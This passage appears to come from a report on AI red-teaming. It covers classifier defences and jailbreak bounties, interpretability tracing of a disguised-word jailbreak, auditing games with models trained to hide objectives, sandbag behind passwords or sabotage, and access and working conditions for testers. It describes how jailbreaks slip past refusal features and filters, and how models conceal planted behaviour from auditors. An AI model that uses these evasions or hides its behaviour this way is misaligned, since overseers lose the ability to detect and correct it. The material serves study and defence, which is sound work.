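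Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science exam, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were not reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

The researchers' fix was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The new tests counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such attacks against the older design and two against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more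 to run than the older design.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper filter in front. It checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. If the filters cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If $c_2$ is 1, the average compute per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, less than half of what it would take to check everything with the better second filter. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable because the second filter checks each flagged exchange before it is refused.

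The first filter now accounted for 77% of the compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second filter, so the average compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores.

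| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk findings | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

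The savings are large, and some come from more efficient software and newer models. There is weaker evidence that the final design is harder to attack. It had one high-risk finding in 198,000 queries, compared with the three or four expected at the older design's rate. If queries were independent and the two designs equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the final design would occur about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment rules between some of the tests.

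How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did, so scientists may be refused more often than the average suggests.

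Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But the two-stage version without the probe had also survived its bounty, and outside experts later found universal jailbreaks of it using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had beaten both Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that checks requests to GPT-5.

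UK AISI doubts that better filters alone will stop such attacks, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, which requires a provider to keep records. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

### How outsiders report flaws

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated attack in advance, and both developed countermeasures. AISI then published the general approach to help other defenders, but withheld the code, the attack text and some details.

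The rules of a bug bounty or prize contest influence which flaws outsiders look for. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objects that OpenAI did not clearly say which flaws it already knew about or whether it had addressed them. She wants developers to publish how they choose which findings to act on, and whether findings lead to real changes or only to documentation.

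Researchers who work outside such programmes risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that this discourages useful research, and proposes two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a developer's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would be a further promise not to close their accounts for this testing. Universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not simply exclude its critics.

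In 2026, what a tester may do still depends heavily on her arrangement with the developer. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans to develop its automated attack, and notes that a standard account would probably have been closed after so many flagged requests. Closing accounts helps guard against criminals, so a developer cannot exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. Vetting people in advance would protect good-faith testers without giving attackers the same freedom, but it would not help someone who comes across a serious flaw by accident.

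Reporting is harder when a flaw affects several developers' models, as many of the winning attacks in Gray Swan's contests did. The finder has to reach the right person at each company, and a company that announces its fix early may alert attackers while the others are still exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. A flaw in an open-weight model could affect every business running its own copy, and the original developer may not know who they are.

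## Attacking a model and reverse-engineering it

A red team can show that an input makes a model fail without knowing why, and a repair made without knowing the cause can be too narrow. Mechanistic reverse engineering, part of the wider field of interpretability, means working out from a model's internal numbers which computations produce its behaviour. A developer could in principle use it to find out what a repair has to change.

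Attacks often lead researchers to look for causes. Shoemaker (2025), in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, gives the example of Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who wrote a program to find inputs that would make a GPT model produce a chosen word. The program also turned up odd tokens, including usernames and scraps of log files from a video game. When they asked models to repeat these "glitch tokens", the models insulted them or gave a different word. Their program could not explain these failures. The pair lost interest in their original search and began tracing where the tokens had come from. The leading hypothesis is that the tokens entered the model's vocabulary but not its training data, so training never adjusted the numbers that represent them.

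### How researchers trace a computation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse-engineering in three steps, which apply to an engine as much as to a neural network. Researchers break the system into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. With a language model, they start from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

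Individual neurons, the small units that produce these numbers, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second program, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme.

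Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related program with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They studied how it got there in four steps:

1. **Record.** They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the sentence.
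2. **Decompose.** They found active features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals, among others.
3. **Trace.** They calculated how strongly each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with the features for capitals to promote "Austin".
4. **Intervene.** They suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento".

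The last step is essential because the first three only produce a hypothesis. The features come from an imperfect copy of the model, and the tracing doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine what information it takes from earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes.

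Some methods use a model's internal activity without reverse-engineering the model. A probe, such as the one Anthropic uses as a filter that takes little compute, starts from a concept like "harmful request" and looks for activity that accompanies it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, so the model may not use that activity to produce its answer. A probe can still be good at flagging harmful requests, even if it doesn't explain how the model handles them.

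### Finding failures and explaining them

Red-teaming and reverse engineering differ in what they ask, what they need and how they go wrong:

| | Red-teaming | Mechanistic reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which inputs make the model fail? | Which computations produce this behaviour? |
| Access | Inputs and outputs are often enough | Weights and internal activity |
| Product | An input, its output and how often it works | An explanation, tested by intervention |
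| Typical error | Missing a failure or misjudging an answer | Accepting a plausible explanation that is wrong or incomplete |

Access to a model's weights is the least reliable way to tell red-teaming from reverse-engineering. A gradient-guided attack needs the weights, but it is still red-teaming because it doesn't explain the model's behavior. Researchers can also use gradients to explain a decision. In gradient attribution, they calculate how much a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's answer, which suggests what the answer depended on.

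Steering is harder to classify as an attack or as reverse engineering. Researchers add a pattern of activity to a model while it runs, such as one associated with honest answers, and see how its output changes. Steering a model into a harmful answer shows that it can produce one, but doesn't identify an input that leads to it. Ordinary users of a chatbot can't change its internal activity, so this result may be weak evidence about the product's safety. But anyone with an open-weight model can steer it, so its developer should treat steering as a possible attack. Steering contributes to reverse engineering when researchers use it to test a hypothesis about a mechanism, as they did with the switch from Texas to California.

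Internal features can also suggest new inputs to test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examined a model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by talking to the model. This is still red-teaming, because the agent was looking for a failure and relied on the model's answers as evidence, using the internals only to decide what to try.

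### Why one jailbreak worked

Lindsey and colleagues used their method on a jailbreak they already knew was partly effective against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked for dangerous instructions but disguised the word that made the request recognisable, so the model had to work it out. Claude refused the plain request at once, but when given the disguised version, it wrote the word and began to answer before refusing.

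The trace suggested that the model had assembled the word from separate pieces, and that no internal feature represented the whole word until it appeared in the answer. The features that normally lead to a refusal therefore had almost nothing to respond to. Someone reading only the conversation might conclude instead that the model had understood the request and ignored the danger.

Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. The researchers suspected that the model now represented the dangerous subject but had not linked it to the user's request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for that specific request where the word appeared, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject in general raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. Without the link, the model started to answer, and its tendency to finish the answer then competed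 with its tendency to refuse.

A transcript alone could not have established this explanation. The explanation suggests that a developer should train the model on cases where the danger becomes apparent only partway through an answer, as well as on disguised words. It also helped attackers, because it suggested a prompt change that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

The account is incomplete. The method traces only active features, so it could not directly show why the refusal features stayed inactive. Part of the mechanism also seemed to depend on attention, which the traces do not explain. The account also covers only one attack on one model.

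Researchers don't know how far such an explanation applies to other attacks. Lindsey and colleagues think that different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found signs of overlap, because they could use a pattern of activity from one class of jailbreaks to weaken other classes. Both groups could be right if attacks disable the same refusal mechanism in different ways. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper tried to predict from internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed, and described the underlying mechanisms as not well understood.

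### Anthropic's auditing game

The researchers in the jailbreak study knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor examining a new model may not know whether it has a hidden flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

In an auditing game, the "red team" plants the flaw and the "blue team" hunts for it, although hunting for flaws is normally the red team's job. Planting the flaw gives the organisers a correct answer to check the blue team's findings against, which ordinary red-teaming lacks.

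The flaw in Anthropic's game was a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. A reward model can have biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, the team taught the language model to exploit such biases in three ways:

- They trained it on fictional documents about a study that had supposedly discovered a list of biases in reward models.
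- They trained it to act on some of those biases, including the one about chocolate.
- They penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its objective secret when asked.

The model then began to exploit biases on the list that nobody had trained it to exploit. For example, after writing a poem, it often added a rhyme about the poem. This suggested that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models as well as separate habits.

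*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to a programming interface did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features from sparse autoencoders, one of several techniques in the game.

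The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe could see inside the model, but it also had the training data, which contained the fictional documents. Auditors could have found the list of biases by searching that data, without looking at any activations, so the team's success doesn't show that auditors need to see inside a model. With only four teams, the auditors' skill may also have affected the results.

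Lindsey and colleagues later examined how the planted objective worked. They found that a feature representing the reward-model biases was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format and kept the same text, the feature was active in only one case. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

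The chocolate habit, by contrast, came mostly from a direct association between recipes and chocolate, though suppressing the bias features still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. A tester chatting with the model could have noticed both habits, but not their partly separate causes. A developer would need to know about these causes because removing the general objective might leave some of the trained habits in place.

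### Repeating the game with AI auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to investigate instead. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Inspecting the features and searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. These success rates may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model with the hidden objective, so outside researchers can test their own methods.

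A single planted flaw is not enough for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught some models their behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

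The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
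|---|---|
| A helper model writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

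The three best tools required no access to the target's internals. They worked because the helper tried many varied inputs. On its own, the investigator often ignored a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs in which the investigator could have the target continue a passage, it never did.

Five internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations and given the same weaker training. When the training against confession was stronger, the investigator did three or four percentage points worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

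A tool can distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed that features related to programming contests were active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

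Internal evidence helped most when it suggested a subject to ask about. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it found it in eight. Two of the helper-based prompting tools did better, with 15 out of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped to find that, but having the target write users' messages did, because it produced messages in which users said they worked for Anthropic.

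### When looking inside adds something

An internal tool can also get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. To rule this out, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and other details. A third of the models explained their rules truthfully, a third had no training in explaining them, and a third confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more.

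When a model's explanation was truthful, asking for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient attribution improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the internal readings mostly reflected the details in the input, such as the car's colour, rather than which of them the decision depended on.

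They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $A_0$ be the best possible accuracy using the ten decisions and the model's explanation, and $A_1$ the best possible accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}I}$$

Here $I$ measures, in nats, how much the tool's output reveals about a new decision beyond what the agent already knows. If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and looking inside the model cannot improve the prediction. Internal tools are therefore most useful when the model's own explanation is missing or false, which is also when an auditor has the most reason to worry.

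All of these tests rely on planted flaws, which may differ from flaws that arise in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that one internal tool's success varied substantially with how researchers had trained a flaw into a model, even among models that displayed the flaw equally strongly. It also suggests that tests on narrowly trained models make internal methods look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted flaws would help with natural ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that poor results on planted flaws are therefore more informative, because a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

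### Looking for models that hide their abilities

Some auditing games also include harmless models, to measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. If nobody notices, a developer might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

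The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless decoys, which could also behave oddly. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three decoys. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

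Probes were more informative than transcripts. They correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also wrongly flagged decoys, and the blue team found their results hard to trust. Training each model on a single correct answer to a question from the test worked best. This restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. A developer could therefore use it to measure what a model can do, but not to tell whether the model had been sandbagging. That measurement may be enough to decide which safeguards the model needs.

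The exercise involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so its results don't establish a general detection rate. The password also made the sandbagging simpler than it might be in a model that decided for itself when to underperform.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result supports the claim that Anthropic's audits would catch open sabotage but is little evidence about whether they would catch a model that conceals it.

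Anthropic combines internal and behavioural methods when it audits real models. For its 2025 assessment of the Claude 4 models, it built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour. In tests, the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic also used its investigator, which can inspect a model's features, on real models. The agent's broad search can reveal strange behaviour that the investigator can then examine more closely.

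### How much access testers need

Outside testers can rarely choose between these methods. They often work through a programming interface, and the developer decides whether to give them more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes white-box access to the model from "outside-the-box" access to information such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. It describes both kinds as "currently highly limited".

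*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, because testers have more methods to choose from. White-box access also poses the greatest security risk, because someone who can see a model's activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of it, possibly including its weights. Developers can reduce the risk by letting testers run their analyses on the company's servers or at its offices.

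Working at a company's offices does not guarantee a thorough investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters compared with the number of queries an auditor can make and the size of the program that analyses the results. They tried different combinations on three tasks:

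| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger analysis program |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped a model's real answer for another | Access to internal activity |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | The first layer of internal activity, with modest gains from more queries and a larger program |

On the first task, a developer could partly make up for withholding a model's internals by allowing more queries. On the second, internal access was decisive. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the analysis program had not been trained on. The first two tasks used small models with few inputs, so the trade-offs may differ for a large language model. Other methods might also do better with the same resources.

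The access a tester needs depends on the claim she wants to support. If she gets a released product to give forbidden instructions, she has shown that its safeguards can fail, and she can estimate how often by repeating the attack. Inspecting the model's internal features cannot replace this test, because a feature may be active without affecting the answer. But to find out whether two failures share a cause, she has to intervene inside the model, because the outputs may look the same either way. Even then she cannot rule out other flaws, since researchers can so far explain only a fraction of a model's computations.

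## Skills, training and working conditions

Testers with the same access to a model can get very different results. In Gray Swan's later contest for attacking agents, only a few of the 464 participants produced the most widely reusable attacks. Some testers are clearly better than others, but it is harder to say which skills make them better.

### What each skill is for

Practitioners name many skills, and the support for them varies:

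| Skill | Task it makes possible | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial thinking | Imagining who would misuse a product, and how | Practitioners' opinion |
| Knowledge of how models are trained | Guessing why a model refused and what to change next | Mostly opinion, with some evidence that experience helps |
| Command of language and persuasion | Rewording a request, playing a role, escalating over a conversation | Indirect evidence from automated attackers |
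| Subject expertise, such as biology, law or child safety | Telling a dangerous answer from a merely wrong one | Evidence that non-experts cannot always judge answers |
| Cultural and linguistic knowledge | Recognising harm that outsiders miss | Evidence for hate speech, opinion for most other harms |
| Software engineering | Sending and sorting thousands of attacks | Suggestive evidence from practice challenges |
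| Experimental design | Telling a real weakness from a lucky try | Evidence from published comparisons that went wrong |
| Clear reporting | Letting a developer reproduce and fix a flaw | Practitioners' opinion |

The evidence that red-teaming takes adversarial thinking comes mostly from red-teamers' own accounts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes one red-teamer's motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." In *AURA*, a study of people who moderate, label or red-team content (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), red-teamers described their methods as intuitive and developed over time. These accounts may well be true, but they give an employer little to test for.

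FAR.AI's leaderboard offers firmer evidence that experience helps, because an experienced red-teamer's attack variants worked far more often on Grok 4.5 than random ones did. But this was only one person, and the result doesn't show whether the advantage came from knowing how developers train models or from having attacked many of them. The evidence on persuasion comes from a study by Panfilov and colleagues in which language models attacked one another. An attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than its science scores did, but it is unclear whether this holds for people.

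Subject expertise matters most when someone has to judge the model's answer after an attack. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations meant to make models misbehave. One pointed out that a jailbroken model may respond to a question about bombs with fictional instructions that would endanger nobody. Another said that machines cannot reliably judge an answer about making poison gas, so a professional has to check it.

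Cultural knowledge also helps testers judge what is harmful. One interviewee asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether prolonged mobile phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic remark that going blind now would save trouble later, while the Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and should keep using the phone. A tester who read only one of the languages would have found only one of these failures. Another interviewee struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. The best measurement comes from Google DeepMind's STAR exercise, in which members of a group targeted by hate speech recognised it more often than other annotators did.

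On the practice site Crucible, people who automated some of their attempts solved more challenges than people who worked by hand, though they may have just been more persistent. Testers who write programs also need to check the data they feed into them. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees used BeaverTails, a dataset that lists more than 100 harmful actions, and found that most entries restated the same few. A program could run through the whole list and appear to have tested far more kinds of harm than it had. Another interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a different dataset because he thought their labels were wrong.

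Few people have all these skills, so teams divide the work. A member of one red team told Zhang and colleagues that the team assigned tasks by members' strengths, but warned against relying on formal expertise alone, because people's own experience also helps them notice harm.

### How training shapes what gets tested

All 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers found them by searching two public websites for red-teaming datasets and papers. They identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those with the most downloads or citations. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The study therefore describes people who publish datasets, mostly at universities, and provides little information about the staff of company red teams.

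Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts too large to cover. They cared about how often their attacks succeeded, how much of the space they covered, how varied the attacks were and what the search cost. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself. They relied on labelled examples and measured success with scores such as F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that are truly bad) with recall $R$ (the share of bad items that get flagged):

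$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a toy shop wants to test a chatbot for children. One tester treats this as a search problem, writes a program that sends 10,000 varied prompts, and reports that 3% of them drew a harmful answer. Another treats it as a detection problem, collects conversations, and trains a classifier to find insulting replies. If the classifier flags 50 replies, of which 40 are insulting, and misses another 40 insulting replies, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. Both testers have produced a respectable number, but neither has asked what a nine-year-old might say to the chatbot, or whether a reply that is fine for an adult would frighten her.

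Alvarado Garcia and colleagues often saw this omission. Their interviewees tended to assess risk for people in general and rarely designed a dataset with particular users in mind, such as children or older adults. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single turns. That count describes their main projects, since one of the 19 also mentioned his team's paper on attacks over whole conversations. The gap is still serious, because Cisco's tests showed that a model can resist most single-message attacks and yet fail against most attacks that unfold over a conversation.

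Choices about harm also reflected what the dataset makers found important or easy to define. One interviewee filled most of his dataset with requests for illegal advice, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and gave less space to fake news about celebrities. For a dataset about stigmas, another interviewee's team asked people for examples and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This process would probably have excluded a stigma that matters only in Nigeria.

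Ten of the 22 had reused somebody else's dataset, so such choices spread. Using the same prompts as an earlier paper makes the results easier to compare, but the researcher also takes over the earlier researcher's idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged it.

Professional rewards may also push researchers toward technical work and away from studying how people use chatbots. One interviewee with a background in machine learning said he didn't much like work on rewriting prompts because it made little technical contribution. A new search algorithm can earn a researcher a publication and recognition from peers. Finding out how teenagers talk to a companion chatbot might do more for safety, but it would require different methods and possibly a different audience.

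The study cannot show how much of this comes from training, because everyone in it had studied computing and there was no comparison group. The researchers link the detection view to a background in natural language processing (computing that deals with human language), but at least three of the 20 people who saw the work as search also named that as their field. Single-turn tests are also cheaper to run and easier to score, which would appeal to anyone on a student's budget. The evidence fits the idea that training narrows a test, but cost and habit could produce much the same pattern.

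Some interviewees wanted help from people outside computer science. One thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are. A few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other research, but none reported red-teaming a language model with an expert from outside computer science.

### The case for literary scholars

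Shoemaker, a literary scholar, argues that people who study literature belong on red teams. Attacks on language models consist of language, or something close to it, and a successful attack raises the question of how the model processed the words. In Shoemaker's view, researchers who study how models work internally mostly interpret failures in order to correct them. Literary scholars interpret for other reasons, and might ask whether "modelling language" is a good description of what these systems do.

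Shoemaker's main example is the "glitch tokens" that made GPT models insult people. Researchers usually picture a model's vocabulary as a space in which words with similar meanings lie close together. Some people discussing glitch tokens online suggested that distances in this space might not mean what researchers had assumed. If so, researchers need a new way to describe how a model represents meaning, and Shoemaker thinks a red team of literary scholars would be well placed to develop one.

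Shoemaker also warns that once a critic publishes an explanation of a failure, a company can use it to patch its product, so the criticism ends up serving the company's profits. Some scholars would regard joining a red team as complicity. Shoemaker answers that if these scholars stay away, computer scientists and private companies will decide by themselves what interpreting a model means.

This is a better reason to have literary scholars explain failures than to expect them to find more. A stronger reason to think they would find more is that many of the attack methods Inie and colleagues recorded depend on genre, character or an invented world, which they study. That knowledge may not make them good at breaking chatbots, though. A developer could test this by giving the same model and the same number of hours to two teams, one made up only of programmers and one that includes literary scholars,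 and counting the distinct failures each team finds.

### Ways into the work

Large companies employ permanent red teams. Microsoft says its team was among the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI, so it needs people who can examine software and people who can judge whether an answer is harmful. According to Gillespie and colleagues, employees who red-team may also work in a company's legal, responsible-AI or trust-and-safety departments, and some do it only occasionally while building a product. In-house red-teamers usually have secure jobs and understand the technology. But they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public.

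Developers also recruit outside experts for particular campaigns. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ideal group depends on the product, and that OpenAI considers profession, education, gender, age, location and languages when choosing testers. More than 50 experts helped to test GPT-4, though Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety. Outside experts bring knowledge the company lacks without becoming employees. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies may reward them with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money.

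Contractors and crowdworkers do some of the more repetitive work. Anthropic hired crowdworkers for its 2022 exercise, and some companies use specialist vendors, often overseas. Each layer of contracting between a tester and the developer makes it harder to establish who is responsible for the tester's working conditions.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute have testers of their own, with access that few other outsiders get.

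Competitions are open to people with no contacts in the industry. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees entered a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and went on to bigger research projects. Competitions are less promising as a source of income, since the prizes in Gray Swan's 2025 contest averaged about $90 per participant. Beginners can also learn from practice sites such as Crucible, free software such as Microsoft's PyRIT, and the Microsoft guide to building a red team.

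Academic groups publish much of the material that others reuse. Of the 107 datasets and code collections that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, 39 came from universities alone and 34 from universities working with companies. Companies alone produced 19, but they presumably keep much of their data private. University researchers depend on companies for access to models. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming study broke the terms of use, as studies of harmful answers are likely to do.

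Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a new source of support for such groups, on 27 July 2026, according to Security Arsenal's *Operationalizing AI Defense* (2026). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* reports that the company has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study or produce. It is also building a network of specialists who can join tests that need knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field. The gifts may help widen the narrow range of testers that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe. But some of the laboratories study how AI can help defenders, so not all of the money pays for red-teaming. A laboratory that hopes for another gift may also hesitate to embarrass Microsoft, even though the first gift had no conditions.

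Applicants may find it hard to learn what a job involves. In a workshop held by Zhang and colleagues, a content worker called the description of an open post on the team "absurdly vague". An interviewee wanted recruits to be honest with themselves about how willing they were to discuss sex, religion and politics, and to understand views they opposed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that job advertisements describe the disturbing material the work involves, so that people can rule themselves out before applying.

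Career prospects are mixed. Most people in the study saw content work, which included red-teaming, as an entry-level job that might lead to design, project management or programming. One had stayed for the chance to advance and had been asked about interviewing for a higher-tier position. Another said the only way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave. Red-teamers also worried about a growing workload, and one said the team was always overbooked. The interviewees were confident that software could not replace them. That confidence may have faded, since the interviews took place in the summer of 2023, well before OpenAI built automated attackers as capable as GPT-Red.

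### What the material does to testers

Red-teamers see material that most people try to avoid, and often they have had to imagine it first. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who tested AI systems, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues about studying white supremacist blogs to learn the writers' language and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that being good at making a model produce harmful answers could make red-teamers feel worse about themselves. They call this moral injury, the distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own values.

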